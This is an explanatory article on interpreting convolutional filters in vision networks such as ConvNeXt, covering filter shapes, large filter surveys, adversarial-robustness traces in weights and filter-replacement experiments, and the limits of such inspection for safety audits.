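# Reading convolutional filters to inspect vision networks, and what it cannot show in a safety audit

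## Convolutional filters and the questions a safety audit asks

A convolutional neural network recognises what is in an image by passing it through many layers of small learned filters. A filter, or kernel, is a grid of numbers, often three by three or seven by seven, and a single network may contain thousands of filters. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the network's other weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Such networks are used to sort photographs, analyse medical scans and detect pedestrians in images from car cameras.

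A safety audit examines a system to support or refute a stated claim about how it will behave in use. Filters are an appealing place to start inspecting a vision network, because in one common design nearly all of them take one of a few shapes familiar from classical image processing. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) presents this regularity as a step towards more interpretable networks, but not as a method of safety auditing. Whether easier-to-read filters help an audit depends on what a filter does inside the network.

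### One filter and one edge

Suppose a small greyscale image is six pixels wide, and every row has three dark pixels of brightness 10 followed by three bright ones of brightness 50. Suppose also that a 3×3 filter has −½, 0 and +½ in its middle row and zeros elsewhere. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) uses this filter as the centred horizontal difference. Applying it to a 3×3 patch of the image means multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it, adding the nine products and writing the sum at the patch's centre. The filter then moves one pixel along, and the process repeats. With these weights, the sum is half of the difference obtained by subtracting the left-hand neighbour's brightness from the right-hand neighbour's.

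| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Filter response | – | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | – |

The responses form a new image, called a feature map, which is zero on the flat areas and 20 along the edge. The map omits the outermost columns because they have no complete patch around them. If the bright half were on the left, the response along the edge would be −20. Adding 100 to every pixel would not change the responses, because the filter's weights sum to zero. A horizontal edge gives no response because the left and right neighbours match. Detecting it requires the same filter rotated by ninety degrees.

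Doubling all nine weights would double the responses without changing their pattern. People who compare filters therefore usually refer to a filter's shape, the spatial pattern of its weights regardless of overall scale or a constant offset. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, match a learned filter to a template x whenever some ax + b comes close to it. Unlike the scale a, the offset b can change the pattern of responses. Adding 1 to each weight of the difference filter changes the four responses to 90, 230, 350 and 450, which mostly track brightness. Lindeberg and colleagues argue that bias terms later in the network can compensate for an offset, but a bias adds the same constant everywhere, whereas the offset adds a multiple of the local brightness.

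Strictly speaking, convolutional layers compute cross-correlations, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* points out. A mathematical convolution first rotates the filter's grid by 180 degrees. This makes no difference for a learned filter, since training can learn the rotated grid just as easily, but it reverses some signs in later formulas.

### Regular, depthwise and pointwise layers

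A colour photograph enters a network as three parallel maps, one each for red, green and blue, and later layers receive and produce many more. Each map is a channel. A regular convolution has a separate spatial filter for every pair of input and output channels. Write Xⱼ for input channel j, Yᵢ for output channel i, Kᵢⱼ for the filter that connects them and ∗ for the sliding operation:

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

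A depthwise-separable layer splits this work into two steps. The depthwise convolution applies one filter, Kⱼ, to each channel without combining the channels. The pointwise convolution, a 1×1 layer, then computes each output at a position as a weighted sum of the channel values at that position.

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is a single number. Scaling a filter's output has the same effect as scaling the filter, so a depthwise-separable layer is a regular layer whose output channels must all apply the same filter shape to channel j, each with its own strength and sign.

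With k×k filters and C channels in and out, a regular layer needs k²C² weights, while a depthwise-separable layer needs k²C + C². For 7×7 filters and 96 channels, that is 451,584 weights versus 13,920. The number of spatial filters matters more to anyone hoping to read the network, and it falls from 9,216 to 96, few enough to print on one page.

### Inside a ConvNeXt block

Much of the research on filter shapes concerns ConvNeXt, a family of networks that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built at Facebook AI Research and Berkeley. They started from an older convolutional design and changed it piece by piece to resemble a vision transformer, a rival type of network. After each change they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The result is a chain of blocks with the same layout, 18 of them in the version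 called Tiny. In a block of the first stage, which has 96 channels, the following happens:

1. A depthwise convolution runs one 7×7 filter over each channel. Liu and colleagues tried sizes from 3 to 11, and accuracy rose from 79.9% at 3×3 to 80.6% at 7×7 before it levelled off.
2. Layer normalisation puts the 96 values at each position on a common scale.
3. A pointwise convolution mixes the channels and widens them fourfold, to 384.
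4. A nonlinear function called GELU lets large positive values through almost unchanged and presses large negative ones towards zero. Older designs put such a function after every convolution, and dropping all but this one raised accuracy by 0.7 points.
5. A second pointwise convolution brings the 384 channels back to 96.
6. A residual connection adds the block's input to its output, as *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) puts it in a compact description of the same block.

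The last step adds the block's input to the correction that the block computes. A filter that outputs zero on flat areas therefore does not remove those areas from what the next block receives.

Only the depthwise step compares a position with its neighbours. Lindeberg and colleagues go further and describe every later step as acting on one position at a time. That is true of the original block but not quite of its successor, ConvNeXt V2, which they use in their experiments. In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) added global response normalisation between the GELU and the second pointwise convolution. This step takes the square root of the sum of a channel's squared values over the whole map, divides it by the average of that number across all channels, and uses the result to scale the channel. It therefore pools positions, but shuffling them would not change the number.

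Some layers outside the blocks also combine adjacent positions. The network's first layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches, and 2×2 layers between the stages halve the resolution. Studying only the depthwise filters leaves out these layers and most of the weights in each block. In a first-stage block, the depthwise filters hold 4,704 of the 78,432 convolution weights, about 6%. In a last-stage block, which has 768 channels, they hold less than 1%. Nearly all of a block's other weights mix channels.

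### Blurs, edges and spots

Three formulas cover most of the shapes that matter here. The Gaussian is the bell curve in two dimensions:

g(x, y; σ) = (1 / 2πσ²) · e^(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

A Gaussian filter blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which the centre counts most. σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. Flat areas keep their brightness, while detail much finer than σ disappears.

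The Gaussian's first derivatives respond to edges:

∂g/∂x = −(x/σ²) · g  and  ∂g/∂y = −(y/σ²) · g

Such a filter has positive weights on one side of the centre and negative weights on the other. It measures how fast brightness changes along one axis after a blur, and it gives zero where brightness is constant. The difference filter in the worked example has no blur, so a single noisy pixel affects it more. Its signs are reversed because of the 180-degree turn. The positive and negative weights of a derivative filter should cancel, which gives a simple check on whether learned weights match the formula. Babaiee and colleagues summed the weights of the learned filters they had put in this class in a ConvNeXt V2 network, and the totals centred on zero.

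Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives the difference of Gaussians, or DoG:

DoG(x, y) = g(x, y; σ₁) − g(x, y; σ₂), with σ₁ < σ₂

The weights form a positive peak inside a shallow negative ring, so the filter responds to spots brighter than their surroundings. Reversing the signs gives a filter that responds to dark spots. Babaiee and colleagues call the two On-Centre and Off-Centre. A crude 3×3 approximation, with 1 in the centre and −⅛ in the eight cells around it, gives 40 for a single pixel of brightness 50 on a background of 10, and 0 for a flat area. The earlier step edge gives −15 on its dark side and 15 on its bright side, so a "spot detector" also responds to edges, but more weakly. A real DoG may not give 0 on flat areas. According to *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021), the positive and negative weights need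 not cancel unless the grid is very large, so a small filter can respond to uniform brightness.

### What it can mean to interpret a filter

Suppose someone examines a depthwise filter deep in a network and reports that it is a horizontal derivative. The report describes the shape of the filter's weights. No images are needed to establish this, and a program can label every filter in the network the same way.

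The filter's shape alone does not show what it picks out in a photograph, because deep in the network its input is a channel that earlier layers have computed, not brightness. If that channel is high wherever there is fur, the derivative marks where fur begins or ends, but a filter of the same shape on a different channel marks something else. Researchers call a channel a unit when they are considering what makes it respond. To find out what that is, they have to run images through the network or synthesise an image that activates the unit strongly, a technique called feature visualisation.

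*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) uses both kinds of reading. It displays the first-layer filters of an older network, AlexNet, as grids of weights, and most of them clearly capture colour or, when the images are preprocessed differently, edges. For deeper layers, it switches to synthesised images and the nine photographs, from a sample of a million, that activate each filter most. The switch makes sense because first-layer weights apply directly to the image and so can be viewed as pictures of the patterns each filter responds to, while deeper weights apply to the maps produced by other layers. Babaiee and colleagues report that most researchers in the field have likewise studied responses, because the deeper weights had been so hard to read.

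An interpretation can also be a causal claim about a unit's role in a decision. An example is the claim that the network outputs "dog" for a photograph partly because the fur unit is active, and that the output would be different if the unit were inactive. Knowing that the unit responds to fur does not establish this, because the later layers may give the unit almost no weight when they separate dogs from, say, wolves. Testing the claim requires altering the unit and observing the output, or tracing the unit's influence through all the later layers.

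### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor usually starts with a claim about the network's behaviour that somebody intends to rely on. One worry is that the network contains a trojan, or backdoor, which is a rule that someone deliberately added to change the output when a particular pattern appears. For example, a road-sign network might classify every sign correctly until a stop sign carries a small yellow sticker, and then classify that sign as a speed limit. Ordinary test photographs contain no such sticker, so the network can score perfectly on them and still contain the trojan.

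A network can also fail without anyone intending it, so an auditor asks whether it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If doctors had laid a ruler beside most of the malignant moles they photographed, a network could score well by detecting rulers. Testing it on photographs from the same clinic would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same rulers.

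The auditor also considers images unlike any in the training set, such as a foggy scene, a scan from a new make of scanner, or an animal that is not among the classes. Some errors are to be expected, so the auditor asks how the network fails. Wrongly marking a scan for a second look does much less harm than marking a tumour as healthy tissue, and low-confidence errors are easier to catch than high-confidence ones.

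The last question is whether the network fails more often for some groups of people than for others. A network with an overall error rate of 2% can have an error rate of 1% for nine-tenths of the people in the images and 11% for the remaining tenth. To compare error rates between groups, auditors need images labelled by group and must decide which groups to compare.

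## Surveys of trained filters

Edge-like filters have been familiar from the first layers of vision networks since 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet. Many resemble Gabor filters, striped patches that fade towards their borders. Most researchers had given up reading the weights of deeper layers, but some have returned to them in filter surveys. They collect the weights of many trained networks and sort or measure them without running any images.

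Most earlier work had dealt with regular convolutions. In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues compared random 3×3 filters from three networks with regular convolutions (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet201) with filters from depthwise networks. Patterns visibly repeated only in the depthwise samples. To check this, they ran k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of groups, each gathered around its own average. They chose three groups because they expected one with bright centres, one with dark centres and one for everything else. Only the depthwise networks produced these groups, although one group in ResNet50 had a centre-surround average that was hard to see in its individual filters. The depthwise samples included 3×3 filters from MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, so filter size does not explain the difference. With only three groups, however, any other recurring shape would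 have been placed in the group for everything else.

### Sorting filters with a single number

The larger survey, *Unveiling the Unseen*, looked for those other shapes. Babaiee and colleagues gathered more than a million depthwise filters of size 7×7, and more than a million of size 5×5, from networks trained on ImageNet. For each size they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. They proceeded as follows:

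1. They subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the result to length one, so that only the shape remained.
2. The encoder passed the filter through layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units to a code consisting of one number between 0 and 1. The decoder reversed these steps. Training made the angle between the original filter and the rebuilt one as small as possible.
3. They fed the decoder 500 evenly spaced codes. This gave a strip of shapes that gradually turn into one another, and they labelled the most prominent stretches of the strip by eye.
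4. To classify the filters, they decoded 10,000 codes and found the decoded shape closest to each filter. If the dissimilarity was below 0.3 for a 7×7 filter, or 0.2 for a 5×5 one, the filter went into that shape's cluster. Otherwise it counted as unclustered.

The 7×7 filters have ten labels: the spot, the cross, the first derivative in each of two directions and the second derivative, each in an On-Centre and an Off-Centre version. Babaiee and colleagues found that a longer code rebuilt the filters more accurately, but they encoded each filter as one number so that people could view the whole range at once and label it. The ten clusters are therefore stretches of a single continuous curve, and a person decided where each stretch begins and ends.

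### How close a match has to be

The threshold determines what "clustered" means. Let f be a learned filter and t a decoded shape, both with mean zero and length one. Their cosine is f·t, which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. Cosine dissimilarity usually means one minus the cosine, and on that definition a threshold of 0.3 accepts any filter with f·t above 0.7. The best-fitting multiple of t then leaves this much of the filter unexplained:

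‖f − (f·t) t‖² = 1 − (f·t)²

At a cosine of 0.7, the remainder is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so a 7×7 filter can count as an On-Centre spot even though half of the variation in its weights is unrelated to the spot. The stricter threshold for 5×5 filters allows a remainder of up to 0.36. Many filters fit far better, and the random samples that Babaiee and colleagues print look clean, but the percentage of filters clustered does not distinguish close fits from borderline ones.

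Pure noise rarely meets the threshold when filters are large. A 7×7 filter with mean zero can vary in 48 independent ways, and a random one has roughly a one in a hundred million chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with a given shape. A 3×3 filter can vary in only eight, which raises the chance to about 1.8% per shape, or nearly 18% for ten well-separated shapes. Babaiee and colleagues found that their autoencoder did not fit 3×3 filters well, and they suspected that the angles between such small filters are too narrow. Neighbouring weights in a trained filter tend to be similar, so learned 7×7 filters vary in far fewer than 48 ways. Comparing them with random filters of the same smoothness would therefore be a harder test than comparing them with pure noise.

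### Which networks match

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the network that Babaiee and colleagues examined most closely, has 6,624 depthwise filters. Of these, 97.33% were clustered, leaving about 177 unclustered. The table gives the clustered share for several networks with 7×7 filters. HorNet, MogaNet and ConvMixer are other depthwise designs, and MogaNet's filters are dilated, meaning that their weights apply to pixels spaced apart. ImageNet-22k is a larger photo collection than the usual ImageNet-1k.

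| Network | Training images | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Filters clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 28 million | 83.0% | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 28 million | 82.1% | 95.21% |
| HorNet Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 22 million | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| MogaNet Small | ImageNet-1k | 25 million | 83.4% | 78.87% |
| ConvMixer 768/32 | ImageNet-1k | 21 million | 80.1% | 56.64% |
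| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | ImageNet-1k | 660 million | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | ImageNet-22k | 660 million | 88.7% | 92.41% |

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks generally have more clusterable filters, and they suggest a link with generalisation. Their figures support this only weakly. MogaNet Small is the most accurate of the five smaller networks in the table, yet it has the second-lowest share of clusterable filters. Within a design, the share usually falls as the network grows and becomes more accurate. In ConvNeXt V2 trained on ImageNet-1k, it drops from 97.33% in the Tiny version to 82.08% in the Huge one. In HorNet, it drops from 80.71% in Tiny to 68.58% in Large, and MogaNet's largest version reaches only 55.30%.

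More training data has no consistent effect either. It raised the share by ten points in ConvNeXt V2 Huge but lowered it from 95.21% to 88.09% in ConvNeXt Tiny. Labeling every filter would be hardest in the largest networks.

The shares for 5×5 filters range from about 50% in some versions of EfficientNet to 87% in one MobileNetV3. The tighter threshold makes these figures hard to compare with those for 7×7 filters.

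The proportions of filter shapes vary less between models than the share of filters clustered. Different sizes of ConvNeXt have similar proportions of spots, crosses and derivatives, and so do different sizes of HorNet. In ConvNeXt V2, 11 versions have one set of proportions and seven have another. When Babaiee and colleagues merged the crosses with the spots, this difference disappeared, and the numbers of bright and dark centres were nearly equal. Spots and crosses may therefore be less distinct than their separate labels suggest.

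### Crosses, squares and one strange layer

The published shares include the crosses, which do not belong to the DoG family. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny they become more common with depth, while spots and first derivatives become rarer, and in the last layer they make up almost all of the common shapes. Babaiee and colleagues propose an approximate formula, the sum of a vertical ridge and a horizontal one:

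exp(−x² / 2σ²) + exp(−y² / 2σ²)

The learned crosses are more concentrated in the centre than this formula allows, and the paper describes the cause as uncertain. The label "horizontal derivative" identifies a known image-processing operation, while "cross" describes only how the weights look.

In almost all networks with 5×5 filters, one or two layers contain solid squares that sit in a corner of the grid instead of the middle. Within each network, the bright and dark squares occupy the same corner. Babaiee and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 twice more from different random starting weights, for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) each time. Both runs showed a similar concentration of shapes by layer, so chance in the starting weights is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that the squares sit in a corner because a larger central block does not fit properly on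 such a small grid.

The most striking anomaly is in layer 14 of HorNet Tiny, where the recognisable filters are largely absent, although layers 13 and 15 have the usual shapes. The other three sizes of HorNet have no such layer, and Babaiee and colleagues could not find the cause. The survey helps an inspector by picking out one layer among 25 without any test images, but it does not establish that anything is wrong with that layer. HorNet Tiny is slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt Tiny, which has no comparable gap. Layer 14 could be a harmless leftover of training, or it could do important work in an unfamiliar way. To find out which, someone would have to alter the layer and measure the result.

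The same limit applies to filters with familiar shapes. Step 1 of the sorting procedure removes each filter's scale, so a filter with negligible weights counts as much as a strong one. A filter also counts even if the pointwise layer after it gives its output almost no weight. The 97.33% is a share of the filters, and the share of the network's computation that passes through those filters could be quite different.

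ConvMixer's filters look like noisy versions of the usual shapes, and its share is low because the noise pushes many of them over the threshold. Babaiee and colleagues trained one ConvMixer for 50 epochs from the usual random weights and another from DoG shapes. The one that started from DoG shapes reached 69.01% accuracy, compared with 66.35% for the other, and 96.03% of its filters were clustered. They ran this comparison only once. They also noted that the filters seemed to change little during training, so most of the 96% probably reflects the initial shapes.

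### Where the finding stops

The survey covers only depthwise layers. It leaves out each network's first layer, which is a regular convolution, because its edge-like filters were already familiar. For 3×3 filters, where the autoencoder had failed, Babaiee and colleagues ran k-means with ten groups on MobileNetV3 and found similar spots and first derivatives. They also looked at RepLKNet-XL, whose filters measure 27×27. DoG-like shapes appear there too, mostly in early layers, and occupy a small area in the middle of the grid. They show selected examples from this network but do not measure how common the shapes are. Later work by some of the same researchers reduces the list to eight filters.

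This method applies to almost nothing in a standard vision transformer. The network cuts the image into patches and passes information between them by attention, which computes for each image how strongly one patch influences another. Only the first layer, which turns patches into lists of numbers, resembles a convolution, and Babaiee and colleagues excluded the equivalent layer from their survey of convolutional networks. Some designs combine attention with depthwise convolutions, and the method could apply to those convolutions.

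### A billion filters from hundreds of networks

A much larger survey covers regular convolutions. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 filters of size 3×3 from 647 publicly available networks. The networks perform 11 kinds of task, including classification, face detection and depth estimation. Their 71 training datasets range from everyday photographs to medical scans, seismic data and astronomy. The collection includes some depthwise designs, such as MobileNetV2, but regular layers must supply most of the filters because they have one for every pair of input and output channels.

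Gavrikov and Keuper did not give the shapes names. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a set of points varies most. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so there are nine such patterns, and adding them up in the right amounts reproduces any filter. For each group of networks, they recorded how often each amount occurs. They then measured the difference between two groups P and Q as

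D(P, Q) = Σᵢ aᵢ · [KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the share of the total variation along pattern i. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

Most of the differences were small. Networks trained on different kinds of images had similar filters, and so did networks trained for different tasks, apart from a few outliers. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNet-9 several times from different starting weights, D stayed below 0.00053. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), an earlier version of the study with 391 networks, reported the largest differences between individual architectures and negligible ones within a family such as ResNet. It also reported larger differences between tasks, but that finding was weaker in the later collection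 of 647 networks. The later collection is heavily skewed towards ImageNet classification, the task for which 355 of its networks were trained.

Babaiee and colleagues reached a compatible result for depthwise layers, where the network's design influenced the mix of filter shapes more than the training data did. This is discouraging for an auditor because spurious cues, like the rulers beside the malignant moles, come from the training data. If filters hardly differ between networks trained on photographs and networks trained on quite different images, their shapes are unlikely to depend on whether a clinic's training photographs include rulers.

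### Degenerate layers

Gavrikov and Keuper found large differences in what they call degeneration, which they treat as a sign of poor quality. One form is sparsity. A filter is sparse if all its weights are close to zero compared with the largest weight in the layer, so it contributes almost nothing to the next feature map. On average, 12% of a layer's filters are sparse, but in about a tenth of layers more than half are.

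Another form is a lack of variety. The measure for this is the entropy of the shares aᵢ within a layer:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

H ranges from 0, when all of a layer's filters are stronger or weaker copies of one pattern, to log₁₀ 9 (about 0.954), when all nine patterns contribute equally. It averages 0.69 over all layers, which corresponds to about five equally strong patterns, and falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. A value close to the maximum is also suspicious because random weights produce it, so the layer may never have been properly trained.

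Gavrikov and Keuper tested what causes degeneration by training networks larger than necessary for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, benchmarks with 10 and 100 classes. Sparse filters were much more common in these networks than in ImageNet classifiers, and the variety of filters fell faster with depth. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, the easier benchmark. Many public networks for medical images also have degenerate layers, with extreme sparsity through the last 80% of their depth.

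Someone who buys a network for reading scans could run this check without any patients' images. A poor result would suggest that the network is too large for its task or was trained on too little data, and that many of its filters could be removed. It would not show which scans the network misreads. Gavrikov and Keuper found large numbers of degenerate filters in networks that perform well. They could not justify a general cut-off for sparsity or low variety, and recommend setting cut-offs case by case.

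### Filters in networks trained to resist attack

The same authors also considered robustness to adversarial attacks, which matters directly to safety. An attacker can make an ordinary image network give a wrong answer with high confidence by changing the pixels so slightly that people barely notice. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes such a change for each training image and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly.

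Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, looked for traces of this training in the weights. They took 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under a standard set of attacks. They compared these with an ordinarily trained network for each of the 13 architectures, which is fairer than comparing unrelated networks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks averaged 86.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.7% under attack. Their ordinary counterparts reached 92.2% on unaltered images, but ordinary training typically leaves a network with zero accuracy under attack.

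The clearest trace of adversarial training was in the first layer. Ordinary CIFAR networks had the expected variety of filters there, but almost all of the adversarially trained ones had many filters that only add up the colour channels at a single position, as a 1×1 layer would. Gavrikov and Keuper believe that these filters, together with the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, remove small changes. Suppose that a filter and the ReLU together output the brightness minus 100, or zero if that is negative. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 60 to 68, the output stays at 0, but if the attacker raises it from 150 to 158, the output rises from 50 to 58. The filter therefore removes the attack from some parts of an image but not others. When Gavrikov and Keuper compared such filters' responses to an image with and without an attack, they found no difference in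 parts of the picture, such as a cat or the background.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues had seen an extreme case of this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In the first layer of their adversarially trained networks, only three filters had nonzero weights, and these acted as thresholds.

In the deepest layers, most filters from ordinary training resemble Gaussian blurs, while those from adversarial training are more varied and complicated. The ordinary network would be easier to read by naming filter shapes, but it is the one that fails under attack. Babaiee and colleagues consider convergence on a few shapes a sign of a good network, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper count a lack of variety as degeneration.

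The two standards can give very different results for the same layer. If a layer contained equal numbers of spots, horizontal derivatives and vertical derivatives, with both signs of each equally common, the autoencoder method would cluster every filter in it. The layer's variation would lie along three equally strong patterns, giving an entropy of log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, just below the 0.5 that Gavrikov and Keuper tried as a lower limit in one of their analyses. Their collection consists mostly of regular layers, so the two groups' findings do not contradict each other, but either standard would need further testing before being applied to the other kind of layer.

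The difference between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks also shrinks as the task becomes harder, with a divergence of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the ImageNet networks had fewer 3×3 filters and were less robust to begin with. The comparison also omits these networks' first layers, which use larger filters. Ordinary ImageNet networks scored very well on variety and sparsity but do not withstand attacks, so Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that good filter quality is not enough to establish robustness. An auditor still has to test the network with attacks.

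### The same patterns from random labels

Regular convolutions may be more orderly than random samples of 3×3 filters suggest. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained a VGG network with regular 7×7 filters on ImageNet, and the individual filters looked smooth and repetitive. For each layer, they then calculated the covariance between the weights at every pair of grid positions across all the filters. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the independent patterns from which the filters are built, much like the patterns that Gavrikov and Keuper obtained by principal component analysis.

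Nearly the same eigenvectors appeared in every layer from the second onwards, though they were slightly wider in the deeper layers. They also appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The layers differed mainly in how much each eigenvector contributed. Networks that share these eigenvectors can still have different filters, because they can combine the eigenvectors in different ways.

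Guth and Ménard then gave the ImageNet photographs random labels. One picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot" and the next "bridge", so the images don't predict the labels and the network can only memorise them. The same eigenvectors emerged, slightly distorted.

This is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Babaiee and colleagues. They trained a ConvMixer for 200 epochs on only ten ImageNet classes, without the usual safeguards against memorising, and its filters lacked clear patterns. Training on CIFAR-10 had the same effect. They took this as a hint that the familiar shapes develop when a network understands images broadly rather than memorising them. If so, an auditor could use filter shapes to detect memorisation. But their experiment changed the amount and variety of the images as well as the degree of memorising, whereas Guth and Ménard kept the photographs and changed the labels.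 This evidence suggests that the patterns are more likely to come from varied images than from correct labels. The two experiments used different kinds of layer and different measures, so the question remains open for depthwise networks.

The labels did affect the weights that mix channels. To isolate these weights, Guth and Ménard built networks with fixed spatial filters, in which the convolutional layers could learn only the mixing. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so they first aligned each pair of networks by their responses to the same images. They then scored the similarity of the mixing weights on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is as close as two samples from the same distribution would be. Two networks trained on the true labels from different starting weights had very similar mixing weights. Two networks trained on different random labels also had similar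 mixing weights, up to the fifth layer. The similarity was only about 0.2 between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. The spatial filters were identical in all of these networks, whichever labels they were trained on.

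## Experiments that replace, freeze or shuffle filters

Researchers test whether a network needs its blur and derivative filters by changing them and measuring accuracy again. Some replace the filters of a trained network and leave every other weight unchanged, so any drop in accuracy comes from the replacement. Others fix the filters before training and let the remaining weights adapt. That tests whether a good network can be built around the chosen filters, which is a much easier test to pass.

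Much of this work concerns a hypothesis from Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* proposes that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. A later paper from the same group narrows this to a single set of eight filters.

### Replacing filters without retraining

To find the eight, Babaiee and colleagues started from the autoencoder method of their survey and decoded 50 evenly spaced codes into 50 candidate shapes. For every learned filter y in a network, they found the candidate x, scale a and offset b that brought ax + b closest to y, and put the result in the learned filter's place. If x has mean zero and length one, the best values are

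a = x · y  and  b = the mean of y's weights

The new filter's weights therefore have the same sum as the old filter's, so both filters respond identically to a uniform patch. The rest of the pattern comes from the candidate. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, this replaces 324,576 depthwise weights with, for each of the 6,624 filters, two numbers and a choice of candidate.

The researchers then ran a greedy search on that network. At each step they tried removing each remaining candidate and dropped the one whose removal reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They sampled four more shapes around each of the ten best, searched again and stopped at eight, just before accuracy collapsed. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after replacement, with no retraining.

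| Network | Learned filters | Original | 50 evenly spaced shapes | 10 evenly spaced shapes | 8 shapes from the search | 8 random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

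The eight shapes came from a search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny alone, yet they also work in HorNet, which has quite different blocks. This is good evidence that the two designs learn similar filters. It is stronger evidence than the survey's percentages, because a poor match would lower accuracy.

However, pure noise is a weak comparison for 7×7 filters, as it was in the survey. The best of eight random filters with independent weights typically captures only about 7% of a learned filter's variation, so accuracy unsurprisingly falls to chance.

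The ten evenly spaced shapes are a better comparison. They come from the same continuous strip of shapes as the 50, but Tiny scores 1.0% with them. Fitting every filter to the nearest of a few familiar-looking shapes can therefore ruin a network's performance if the shapes are slightly wrong. Labeling a filter "derivative" leaves out details of its shape that the network depends on.

### The eight filters

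Babaiee and colleagues print the weights of all eight filters. The table describes the largest weights in each one and gives the number of filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny that Lindeberg and colleagues matched to an idealised version of that filter.

| Filter | Largest weights | Closest classical operation | Filters assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 just below the centre, −0.23 at the centre | Off-centre difference | 164 |
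| 2 | 0.85 just right of the centre, −0.46 at the centre | Off-centre difference | 132 |
| 3 | 0.88 just above the centre, −0.36 at the centre | Off-centre difference | 211 |
| 4 | 0.87 just left of the centre, −0.35 at the centre | Off-centre difference | 167 |
| 5 | 0.54 on the left, −0.53 on the right | Horizontal Gaussian derivative | 154 |
| 6 | −0.47 above, 0.68 below | Vertical Gaussian derivative | 705 |
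| 7 | 0.98 at the centre, up to −0.07 around it | Difference of Gaussians, or sharpening | 915 |
| 8 | 0.92 at the centre, about 0.16 beside it | Narrow Gaussian blur | 4,176 |

The narrow blur accounts for 63% of the network's filters and the sharpening filter for another 14%. These two types are alike, and both resemble a filter with a single nonzero weight in the middle, which copies its input unchanged. Once that filter's mean is subtracted, its cosine is about 0.99 with Filter 7 and about 0.93 with Filter 8. Most of the network's filters therefore best match a shape dominated by one central weight, though they are not all plain copies, because the offset b can change what such a filter does.

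The list also leaves out the crosses that were common in the survey's last layers. The matching procedure has to assign them to one of the listed shapes, most likely the narrow blur. Eight shapes are therefore enough to keep accuracy acceptable under this procedure, but this does not establish how many distinct shapes training produces.

### The photographs behind the average

For ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the fall from 83.0% to 76.7% is a loss of 6.3 percentage points. ImageNet accuracy is measured on 50,000 photographs, so the altered network classifies 3,150 fewer of them correctly. That is a net figure. If L photographs change from right to wrong and G change from wrong to right, then

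L − G = 3,150

The original network gets 8,500 photographs wrong, so the number that changed from wrong to right (G) can be anything from 0 to 8,500, and the number that changed from right to wrong (L) can be anything from 3,150 to 11,650. In total, between 3,150 and 20,150 photographs could have changed in one of these two ways. Others may have changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

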